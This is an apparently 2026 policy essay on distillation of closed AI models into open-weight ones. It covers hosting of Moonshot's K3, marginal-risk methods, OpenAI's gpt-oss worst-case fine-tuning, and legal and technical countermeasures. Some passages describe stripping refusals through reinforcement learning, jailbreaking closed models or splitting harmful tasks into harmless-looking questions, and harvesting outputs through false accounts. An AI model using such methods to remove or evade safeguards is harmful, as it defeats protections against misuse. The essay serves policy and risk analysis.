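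People can also rent the equipment. At an illustrative price of $6 an hour for each B300, eight of them would cost about $1,150 a day. A company that rents out bare machines may not know which model its customer is running.

Most people will use K3 through a hosting company, which can monitor customers, ban them or drop the model. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $15 per million output tokens. Three days later, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 through the hosting company Fireworks (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). These companies began offering K3 within days of the White House accusing Moonshot of copying Fable.

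The hosts made K3 more widely available. A week before the weights came out, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't.

Refusing to host K3 would work as a recall only if nearly all hosts did it. Governments could put legal pressure on hosts. Moonshot also has some influence, because its licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to have a separate agreement, which Moonshot could withhold. But smaller hosts don't need the agreement, and some companies may ignore the licence. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Anthropic has no licence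 to enforce here, even if Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers.

### Cheaper hardware and smaller students

The cost of running a large model is only a temporary barrier, because better software can lower it without changing the weights. In one method, a small model predicts the next few tokens and K3 checks them together instead of generating them one at a time. The Hugging Face user reports that this raised K3's speed for each customer from 118 to 370 tokens a second in one set of tests on the same type of hardware.

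Smaller models can also do some of a large model's work, as the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 did. But a smaller model distilled from K3 might write ordinary programs well and still lack whatever ability made K3 dangerous.

If the cost of equipment for a given ability falls by a factor f each year, the time until it drops from C to B is

t = ln(C/B) / ln f years

Suppose an ability needs $400,000 of equipment today and becomes widely affordable at $4,000. If the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, it reaches $4,000 in 4.2 years. If it falls to a tenth each year, it gets there in two. These rates are only illustrative, but at rates like these, a barrier of several hundred thousand dollars could disappear within a few years.

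### Do old models stop mattering?

Alpaca and WizardLM-2 are still available, but few people worry about them now because other free models are better at almost everything. Moonshot replaced its own K3 after 100 days, when it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Hacking ability can become less useful in a similar way, because defenders can fix the flaws that a model is able to find. This is why selected defenders got Mythos first. They had a head start of about five months over users of the open-weight GLM-5.3, and any flaw they fixed in that time is no use to an attacker running GLM-5.3. But many organisations are slow to install updates, and an old model is good enough to attack a system that hasn't been updated. Users can also improve old weights by fine-tuning them or giving them newer tools.

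Some harms don't depend on staying ahead of defenders. The *International AI Safety Report* says in its November 2025 update that people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material mostly use modified open-weight image models. Older models remain just as useful for this after newer ones are released.

Biological weapons are the most serious case. A software company can patch a flaw on millions of computers, but nobody can update human bodies that way. Vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies help, but they take time to develop and reach only some people. Instructions for making a dangerous virus could therefore stay useful for decades, and someone needs to succeed only once. Even withdrawing a closed model would come too late if a user had already learned enough from it.

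The same November 2025 update reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added stronger protections to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology too, they should be reaching the same level around now. But overall scores are a poor guide to ability in biology, and a developer that filtered its pretraining data could keep much of this knowledge out of its model.

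### When access becomes permanent

Access to a closed model gives the public an ability that nobody can withdraw only if several conditions are met. Someone has to save enough useful answers from the model, and a student model trained on them has to learn something it wouldn't have learned from open-weight teachers or its own practice. The student's developer then has to publish the weights, and someone has to copy them before the developer can take them down. For the ability to matter, people also need hardware to run the student, or a host willing to run it for them, before defenders can counter the ability.

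Alpaca met most of these conditions within weeks, but it wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. People have saved Fable's answers and published student models that run on one graphics card, but nobody has shown that those models acquired the hacking skill that worried the government. K3 is permanently public, but people still dispute how much of its ability came from closed models.

The ability can still be withdrawn if the student's weights are kept private and secure, but only by the student's developer or a government with power over it. The ability may never reach the public if it depends on reasoning hidden from the closed model's customers, or requires a larger model than the student. If a published model is so large that people need a host, and nearly all hosts refuse to run it, most people can't use it for a few years. That delay could give software companies time to fix the flaws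 the model can find. It would do much less to prevent a biological attack, because a well-funded group could run the model privately from the first day.

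## How should the marginal risk of an open release be judged when models copy one another?

The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, described broad agreement that marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists, should guide decisions about openness. Copying makes marginal risk harder to estimate, because the alternatives to a developer's model may have been trained on the outputs of that developer's own models.

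### Six steps, one threat at a time

Kapoor and colleagues set out an influential method in February 2024, adapting it from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst picks one specific kind of misuse and works through six steps. The misuse must be specific because a heading such as "cybersecurity" covers quite different threats. The table summarizes their two trial runs.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
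|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to states | Individuals or groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences without open models | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove known images |
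| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers doing this with an open model | Many cases; users can fine-tune an open model on a particular person |
| 5. Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

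"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk as low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake images. It also reviews seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six, which explains some of the disagreement about open models. One study showed that a model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the web, so the study didn't show that the model added any risk.

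The verdict on hacking is out of date. By August 2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own. An old assessment should therefore be repeated before anyone relies on it. This doesn't count against Kapoor and colleagues' method, because they had expected marginal risk to change as models and defences did.

### What would happen otherwise

The fourth step comes down to a subtraction:

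marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

E stands for the expected amount, which is the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of an attack that does 500 units of harm adds 5 units.

Most disputes are about the second term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would do 12 units of harm a month after a release.

| What people are assumed to have without the release | Harm per month | Marginal risk |
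|---|---|---|
| Only technology from before modern AI | 2 | 10 |
| Closed models with working safeguards as well | 4 | 8 |
| A similar open-weight model as well | 11 | 1 |

If a similar open-weight model really is available, the developer should use the last row, because holding back its own model would prevent only 1 unit. The first row shows how much AI as a whole has added, which matters to a government, but no single developer can reduce that figure to zero. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

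The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open weights in July 2024. Its *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from smaller AI models and other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open weights already in circulation. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the government should not restrict open weights.

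Copying affects all three parts of this baseline. The closed teacher belongs to the first part, models with fewer than 10 billion weights to the second, and the teacher's larger published students to the third. The second part includes DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student, which learned from a model almost 100 times its size. Each round of copying can therefore raise the baseline and make the next open release look less risky.

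NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may emerge only after its release.

### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to get that evidence before publishing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe playing the part of an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million.

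The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. It then refused almost nothing, and its score on general science questions did not fall. For biology, they also trained the model to browse the web and to use expert data, including laboratory procedures with errors that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted for the model in training to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

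They compared the altered model with o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long questions on making biological weapons | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
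| Errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside group | About level | About 3 to 5 points above R1-0528; the other two not tested |

The hacking training achieved little. The altered model still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the altered model's failures were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early, which training on more security puzzles was unlikely to fix.

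OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below "High", a level of dangerous ability defined in the company's safety rules. It also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much the second conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally ahead. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, OpenAI added both models to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen during the assessment because two other companies had released their models first.

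Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But they judged risk by test scores alone, though they acknowledged that ease of use could matter too. gpt-oss-120b fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. R1-0528 has 671 billion weights and Kimi K2 about a trillion, so an attacker would need a much bigger machine for either. An open release can add risk by making an existing ability cheaper to run, which a comparison of scores would not show.

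All three models that gpt-oss was compared with came from companies that US agencies later accused of harvesting the outputs of American closed models. If the accusations are right and training on those outputs made the three models more capable, closed models, perhaps including OpenAI's own, had raised the baseline that made gpt-oss look safe to release. The agencies also list the smaller gpt-oss-20b among the models whose outputs Moonshot trained on, so OpenAI's open release may have raised the baseline again.

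### Five small steps

Suppose the limit on added risk is 5 units per release, and developers publish five models that each add 4. Every release is within the limit, but together they add 20 units, four times the per-release limit.

The steps add up exactly if each developer measures from the situation that the previous release left behind. Let H₀ be the expected harm before the first release, H₁ the expected harm after it, and so on:

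(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (H₅ − H₄) = H₅ − H₀ = 20

The terms in between cancel. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that a company or regulator must first decide how much total risk is tolerable. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release being a clear jump.

A limit on the marginal risk of each release also rewards developers for taking smaller steps. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can stay under the limit by spreading the same increase over more releases in the same period. Limiting each developer's monthly increase would prevent this, but the total could still rise faster than that limit, because ten companies that each add 1% a month add about 10% between them.

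One commenter objected that risks from different developers can overlap. In the commenter's example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.3%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds less than 3 points. This is a good argument against multiplying risk by the number of developers. It also shows why a small marginal risk is poor reassurance, since the third developer could report a modest increase when the chance of catastrophe is already 86.4%.

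Better defences can offset part of the accumulation. If they remove 3 units in each of the four gaps between the five releases, the total rises by 8 units instead of 20. Whether open releases lead to a dangerous total therefore depends on both the models and how quickly people take defensive measures, such as fixing software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The subtraction still works for a single decision. The fifth developer can't undo the 16 units that came from the first four releases. It can prevent only its own 4, so it should weigh those 4 against the benefits of releasing. But the example undermines the limit of 5, because that limit doesn't restrict the number of releases.

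### When a closed release leads to an open one

NTIA and OpenAI were both judging open releases. A closed release can also put an ability into open weights, if someone trains on the model's answers and publishes the result. A rough estimate of the harm this causes is:

harm through copying = p × h × t

Here p is the chance that someone makes and publishes such a copy, h is the monthly harm from a copy without safeguards, and t is the number of months by which copying brings the ability forward. Only those months count, because other developers would have published an equally capable model by the end of them anyway. With invented values of 0.6 for p and 10 units for h:

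if copying saves six months: 0.6 × 10 × 6 = 36 units

if copying saves one month: 0.6 × 10 × 1 = 6 units

A developer willing to accept at most 20 units from this route would hold the model back in the first case and release it in the second. The chance of copying matters less here, because raising it from 0.6 to 1 increases either figure by only two-thirds. Nobody has measured the time saved, which could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a year.

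The monthly harm is uncertain too, because it isn't clear how much of a teacher model's most dangerous skill a student model learns. The harm is also unlikely to stay constant, because defenders can use the closed model to fix flaws before a copy appears, as some organisations did with Anthropic's Mythos. A closed release that gives defenders a long enough head start could reduce harm overall.

Having several possible teachers creates a further problem. Suppose any one of three closed models would bring the copy forward by six months. If one developer holds its model back, the copier uses another, and the copy arrives on the same day. Each developer can correctly say that its own release saved the copier no time, yet if all three had held back, they would have prevented 36 units of harm. Anthropic says Zhipu switched teachers in this way when Fable's safeguards obstructed it.

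*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses asbestos to illustrate the same kind of problem. A worker works in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable.

Closed developers have a strong reply to this. Whoever harvested their model's outputs may have lied about their identity and broken their contract, and then chose to publish the new model themselves. Others may copy that model in turn, and no company can be responsible for everything that follows.

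But Anthropic can consider the harm it expects other companies to cause when it makes a decision, without accepting responsibility for what they do. The campaigns it has reported give it every reason to expect companies to harvest its next model. The formula also limits how far ahead Anthropic needs to look, because once the first copy is public, later copies mostly repeat an ability that people already have. The main exceptions are smaller student models that bring the ability to cheaper computers.

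### A circular argument

A dangerous ability can reach the public without safeguards when two developers each make an argument that sounds reasonable alone. A closed developer may concede that its model has the ability but argue that API access is acceptable because safeguards keep most people from misusing it. An open-weight developer may then argue that its own release adds nothing because people can already get the same ability through the API, even though the case for the API depended on those safeguards.

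The baseline should include the closed model's safeguards as well as its ability. In the earlier invented example, people did 4 units of harm a month with guarded closed models and 12 after an open release. The release therefore added 8 units a month, even though the open and closed models were equally capable.

The open-weight developer's best reply is that the closed model's safeguards may not work. Attackers can jailbreak a closed model or break a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that analysts should examine a closed model's defences before assuming that it is safer. If safeguards stop almost nobody, the baseline is close to 12 and the release adds little risk. The closed developer can reply that its safeguards stop many attackers and that, unlike the publisher of open weights, it can improve them after release. Researchers can settle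 much of this by measuring how often attackers get useful help from the version of the closed model that customers use.

OpenAI's assessment didn't measure that. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by evading the real product's safeguards. This was a reasonable way to judge gpt-oss's ability, but using it as a baseline for harm would assume that o3's safeguards do nothing. Outside reviewers recommended scoring closed models' refusals as zero to see how far an open model could fill the gaps, which would have come closer. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

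### Clauses for lowering safeguards

Closed developers can use the same reasoning to relax their own safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety rules of April 2025, which let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

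Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies had published rules that referred to competitors' models in some way. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", though it would then press the US government to act. Google DeepMind said it might accept weaker security for a model no more capable than less secure ones already available. Microsoft's rules took account of existing open-weight models. Amazon's rules were vaguer, comparing a model with "existing tools".

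Meta's rules set the most demanding test. A model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two equally dangerous models are available and either would be enough to enable the catastrophe, neither meets that condition.

A company relying on such a clause has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and what would happen if the company weakened its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this reliably, since they struggle to evaluate even their own models. When the competitor's model is open-weight, the first two are easier to assess and the clause is easier to invoke, because anyone can download the model, test it and see that it comes with no account checks or monitoring.

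Weakening a closed model's safeguards adds no risk only if attackers already know about a competitor's open model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Using Claude takes only a browser, for example, while running Kimi K3 privately takes expensive hardware, bought or rented, and the skill to set it up. If Anthropic weakened Claude's safeguards because K3 existed, it could help attackers who would never have managed to run K3.

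Some harms grow with the number of users, even if every attacker could easily switch to another model. A model that gives bad medical advice hurts more people when more people use it, whatever other models are available.

Copying could make these clauses circular. A competitor could train on a closed model's answers and publish the student without comparable safeguards, and the closed developer could then cite the student as a reason to weaken its own protections. OpenAI's clause, as quoted, makes no exception for a competitor's model that learned from OpenAI's. Anthropic came close to this kind of argument over Fable 5's withdrawal, pointing out that Kimi K2.7, from a company it accuses of harvesting Claude's outputs, could produce the same hacking results. But Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards before bringing the model back.

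According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the original version had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level of ability. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says these reports are meant to be candid about the total risk even when a model adds little to it. That would let readers see accumulated risk that separate marginal assessments hide. thezvi nevertheless calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

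### What openness adds

An estimate of marginal risk can't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues say their own method provides no way to weigh benefits against risk or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Tse and colleagues list several benefits of releasing a model openly. Safety researchers can study its internal workings, hospitals can keep patient data on their own computers, and people can adapt the model to languages that commercial developers neglect. Defenders can run it on their own systems to look for flaws.

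These benefits accumulate in the same way as the harms. If each of the five releases in the earlier example brought 6 units of benefit, together they would bring 30 units against 20 of harm, and a rule that stopped the series after the first release would give up more benefit than the harm it prevented. Comparing benefits and harms in the same units can mislead, though, because many small conveniences may not make up for a slight chance of a pandemic, even if their expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

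An open-weight developer also has to measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If similar open models already exist, its own release adds little danger, but it may not add much benefit either. gpt-oss had a stronger case for release because it offered strong performance on modest hardware. Its marginal risk may even have been negative for people who switched from DeepSeek's models, since gpt-oss seems to resist jailbreaks much better than those models do.

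### Fixed baselines, shared limits and counted copies

The simplest way to account for accumulating risk is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes standards set at a past date from assessments of what a new model adds. If all five developers in the example had measured risk from before the first release, the second would have found a total of 8 units, exceeding the limit of 5. Copying can't weaken this test because the baseline stays the same however many student models are released.

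A fixed baseline penalizes developers who release late. Once less careful companies have pushed the total risk to 20, a sixth developer fails the test even if its model adds no risk, and withholding that model protects nobody. The limit would also block a safer model that might have drawn users away from the dangerous ones. A fixed baseline works best as a warning that the total risk is too high, which is more useful to a government than to the sixth developer.

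European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, a rule Williams and colleagues mention in a footnote. This test is also relative, but its standard rises as systems become safer. Under the AI companies' clauses, the standard can fall to just above that of the least careful competitor. Applying the transport rule to open weights would mean comparing a new model with the best-protected model of similar ability, which might well be a closed one.

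A cumulative limit would cap the total from all releases over a set period, such as a year. With a cap of 10 units, two of the five releases could go ahead. Someone would have to decide which two, and if the first two were allowed, developers would have a reason to rush. The cap would also have to cover companies in the United States and China, and no body has the authority to enforce that.

Tse and colleagues more modestly ask developers to review periodically whether the trend across releases has changed the right threshold for publishing. They also recommend the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. This tiering brings back a moving baseline, because a dangerous model would qualify for lighter checks if its developer waited for closed models to improve. Their framework partly guards against this with "red lines", levels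 of danger at which a developer should suspend a release. Z.ai, one of the companies accused of harvesting, helped to write the framework, so at least one developer of leading open models has endorsed these ideas in principle. Özcan and colleagues note that without a common standard, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent with hardly any testing.

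A fixed baseline and a cap on open releases both leave out the closed models whose outputs are used to train open ones. To cover those models, a closed developer would have to include likely copies in its own risk assessment. Suppose its service would cause 2 units of harm directly. Adding the earlier estimates for copying brings the total to 8 units if copying saves one month and 38 if it saves six. The developer could publish this range and its assumptions about p, h and t, which outsiders could then challenge. If several closed models could be copied with equally good results, each developer's separate figure could be close to zero, so a regulator would have to estimate their effect jointly.

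The closed developer and the company that publishes the copy could each have prevented the same 36 units, so each should count all 36 when making its own decision. A regulator calculating the total for a cumulative limit should count them only once.

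## Where can the chain be interrupted, and at what cost?

A closed model's developer can, on its own, make the model's outputs harder to harvest, but once they have been harvested, it needs a court to stop the training or a government to punish the companies responsible. No measure can delete every copy of a published model, though some could make those copies riskier or harder to use. Each measure also burdens people who have never harvested anything.

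### Checking customers

An identity check is meant to make a ban last. If opening an account requires only an email address, someone Anthropic bans can return the same day. If it requires a passport or a company registration, returning is slower and more expensive, and Anthropic knows whom to sue. But honest customers also have to hand over documents that could leak, and people without the right documents lose access.

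Resellers matter so much because checking the account holder reveals little about who else uses the account. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that resellers earn more the more access they sell. It thinks no single AI company can change that incentive.

Providers can also look for harvesting in their traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large company would. But a start-up on launch day or a university running a benchmark can produce similar traffic.

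Even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest customers, because there are so many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to harvesters. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

harvesters flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

honest customers flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

About 91% of the flagged accounts belong to honest users. The provider can require stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more harvesters.

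### Hiding the reasoning

Some providers that hide reasoning traces show customers a summary instead. A provider can also encrypt the trace. The customer's software then receives a block of text it can't read and sends it back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added to these protections in October 2026. A new function called "preserved thinking" restricts users from changing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic also isolated its models from one another more strictly.

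Hiding a model's reasoning takes away one way for honest customers to check its work. A programmer who gets a wrong answer can't see where the reasoning failed, and a summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Customers generally pay for the hidden tokens too. Restricting changes to a conversation could also inconvenience developers whose software shortens or corrects long conversations.

Hiding reasoning traces doesn't affect the traces people have already saved. Developers can also use traces from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which show their reasoning in full. The *s1* model performed better when trained on R1's traces than on Gemini's. Hiding traces therefore protects whatever is special about the newest closed models, but it can't stop a developer from training a model to reason.

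### Altering the answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected harvesters. Unlike a ban, this doesn't immediately reveal that the provider has noticed, so the harvester keeps paying for text that is worth less. Once it suspects the alteration, it has reason to doubt everything else it collected from the same source. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar point in April, when Axios quoted him saying that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

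In the example above, however, 9,990 honest customers would also get the altered answers. A wrongly banned customer can complain, but someone who gets a slightly worse answer about a drug dose or a security bug won't know to. Customers who learn that a provider alters answers may also start to doubt the unaltered ones.

The provider could reduce the harm by leaving out explanations instead of adding mistakes. A short, correct answer still serves most customers, and it teaches a student model less. If a provider did add mistakes and the student's developer published the weights, the mistakes would reach everyone who downloaded the model, including companies uninvolved in the harvesting. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check what they collect for such countermeasures, so the mistakes that reached the public would tend to be the hardest to spot.

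### Sharing warnings

A harvester that loses one teacher can try another, as Anthropic says Zhipu did. The agencies list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. If each of the four providers had an independent 80% chance of stopping a particular campaign, the chance that all four would stop it is

0.8⁴ = 41%

and the harvester would have a 59% chance of keeping at least one teacher. Sharing warnings improves these odds, because a campaign that one provider has identified becomes easier for the others to find.

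Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, citing Bloomberg, says that as of April 2026 the companies were holding back because they weren't sure how much antitrust law lets competitors share. Its author thinks a court would probably allow narrow sharing of technical warnings, but expects cautious company lawyers to limit it anyway. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a public statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, which Congress turned into a legal protection the following year.

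The antitrust worry has some basis. If one provider wrongly flags a customer, that customer could lose access to all of them, and a company could use the system to shut out a start-up that threatens its business. In a follow-up memo from spring 2026, IAPS says the government should study the legal barriers, but that any solution must preserve competition and customers' privacy. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a more hostile analysis, which describes the Forum's and the government's work as a new round of technology controls against China.

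Even perfect coordination among the closed developers would leave harvesters with open-weight teachers, which nobody can cut off.

### Contracts and copyright

A provider can't see whether a developer is training a model on its outputs, so it has to rely on the law to prevent this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, according to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks this term, and can sue. But the term doesn't bind another developer who trains on outputs that the customer has posted publicly.

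Providers have rarely enforced these terms, and Nathan Lambert shows in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* how hard it is to say where they stop applying. Suppose a developer uses GPT to write examples for a small model that converts PDF files to clean text, runs that model on a huge number of documents, then trains a third model from scratch on the converted text. It is unclear whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT. Its training data may not include any sentences GPT wrote, but the developer couldn't have built it the same way without GPT.

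Strict enforcement would heavily affect small developers. Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely trained on some text from Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Copyright protects the closed developer even less. American law protects works by human authors, so it is doubtful whether anyone owns a copyright in a model's answers. Legal Layer cites Louis Tompros, who teaches intellectual property at Harvard, as saying that copyright is little help to a provider here. OpenAI's position is weaker still because its terms assign the rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it.

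If a court did find a copyright in the closed model's outputs, the student model's developer could still argue fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges disagree about when it covers training. In February 2025 a Delaware court rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had trained a competing legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries. Courts in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* later accepted it for generative models. Closed developers rely on fair use themselves when writers and news organisations sue them, so a company that defeated the defence in a distillation case could have the ruling used against it in a later copyright case.

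### The trade-secret argument

Trade-secret law looks more promising for closed developers because it punishes people who acquire a secret by improper means. But it allows reverse engineering, as the US Supreme Court recognised in *Kewanee Oil* in 1974, so anyone who buys a machine can take it apart and use what they learn.

Legal Layer argues that an API customer, unlike the buyer of a machine, only has permission to use the service on stated conditions. American courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering. The secret would be the model's learned behaviour, including the weights that produce it, but not a general ability such as being good at mathematics.

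The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. A competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of insurance quotes from a public website and rebuild the database behind it. Anyone could get a single quote for free, but the courts held that taking so many with bots was misappropriation, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2024. Anthropic could make a similar argument about 151 million exchanges.

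Legal Layer admits that the comparison has a serious weakness. The competitor in *Compulife* was copying the database record by record, but a student model's developer doesn't recover the teacher's weights. The developer uses the teacher's answers to infer how it tends to respond, which sounds a lot like the reverse engineering that the law allows. Critics could add that Congress chose to protect reverse engineering, and that a company shouldn't be able to cancel a federal right through its terms of service.

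Legal Layer's reply works well for covert harvesting. The federal statute's definition of improper means includes electronic espionage, so a provider could argue that using false accounts is illegal whatever the contract says. The reply is much weaker against a start-up that pays for access under its own name and ignores one clause, because the case then depends almost entirely on breach of contract. No court has decided either question. IAPS called the trade-secret theory "a novel interpretation" in its first memo. In its second, it asked Congress to declare that companies officially identified as harvesters are connected to trade-secret theft, which would be unnecessary if the law were already clear on this point.

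European law similarly permits reverse engineering but allows contracts to prohibit it. Its copyright exception for text mining covers only works that the miner could lawfully access, so anyone who used false credentials to gain access would lose the exception.

Trade-secret law might also affect people who use weights already in circulation. Liability can extend to someone who knew, or had reason to know, that a secret came to them improperly. According to Legal Layer, this would be very hard to prove once a developer has cleaned and mixed the text. The government's public accusations could make it a little easier, since a company that downloads Kimi K3 now can hardly claim to be unaware of them. But a company can be aware of an accusation without knowing whether it is true.

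The risk falls on businesses that have no way of checking whether a model's developer broke anyone's terms. Legal Layer advises them to demand a written guarantee that it didn't, but concedes that a developer that doesn't know where its training data came from can't honestly give one.

### What Washington has done

The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memorandum from its science office to the heads of government departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, the White House promises to tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against the foreign companies responsible. It also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses, including in open-weight models. The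 joint advisory in September provided some of the promised information and advice.

NSTM-4 contains no penalties. IAPS criticizes it for not specifying which legal powers the government would use. NSTM-4 also doesn't address the chips harvesters need for training, or Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries.

The most ambitious bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which foreign companies have carried out a "model extraction attack". It would publish their names, and officials would vote on restricting exports to them. The president could also freeze their property.

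As introduced, the bill's definition of an attack covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the person or company doing it gets past access controls, uses false credentials or breaks a term that specifically forbids such training. A customer who pays under its own name but breaks such a term therefore meets the definition, as does an operator of thousands of false accounts.

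The bill also applies beyond China. Its "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they live. It would cover a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, but not xAI, which has admitted to partly distilling OpenAI's models, because xAI is American.

The Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes critics' objection that the bill would let private companies decide what the government punishes, because companies write their own terms and can change them at any time. Critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want public evidence for every name on the list and explicit protection for open-source work and safety research. These changes would exempt the French start-up without helping anyone who uses false accounts.

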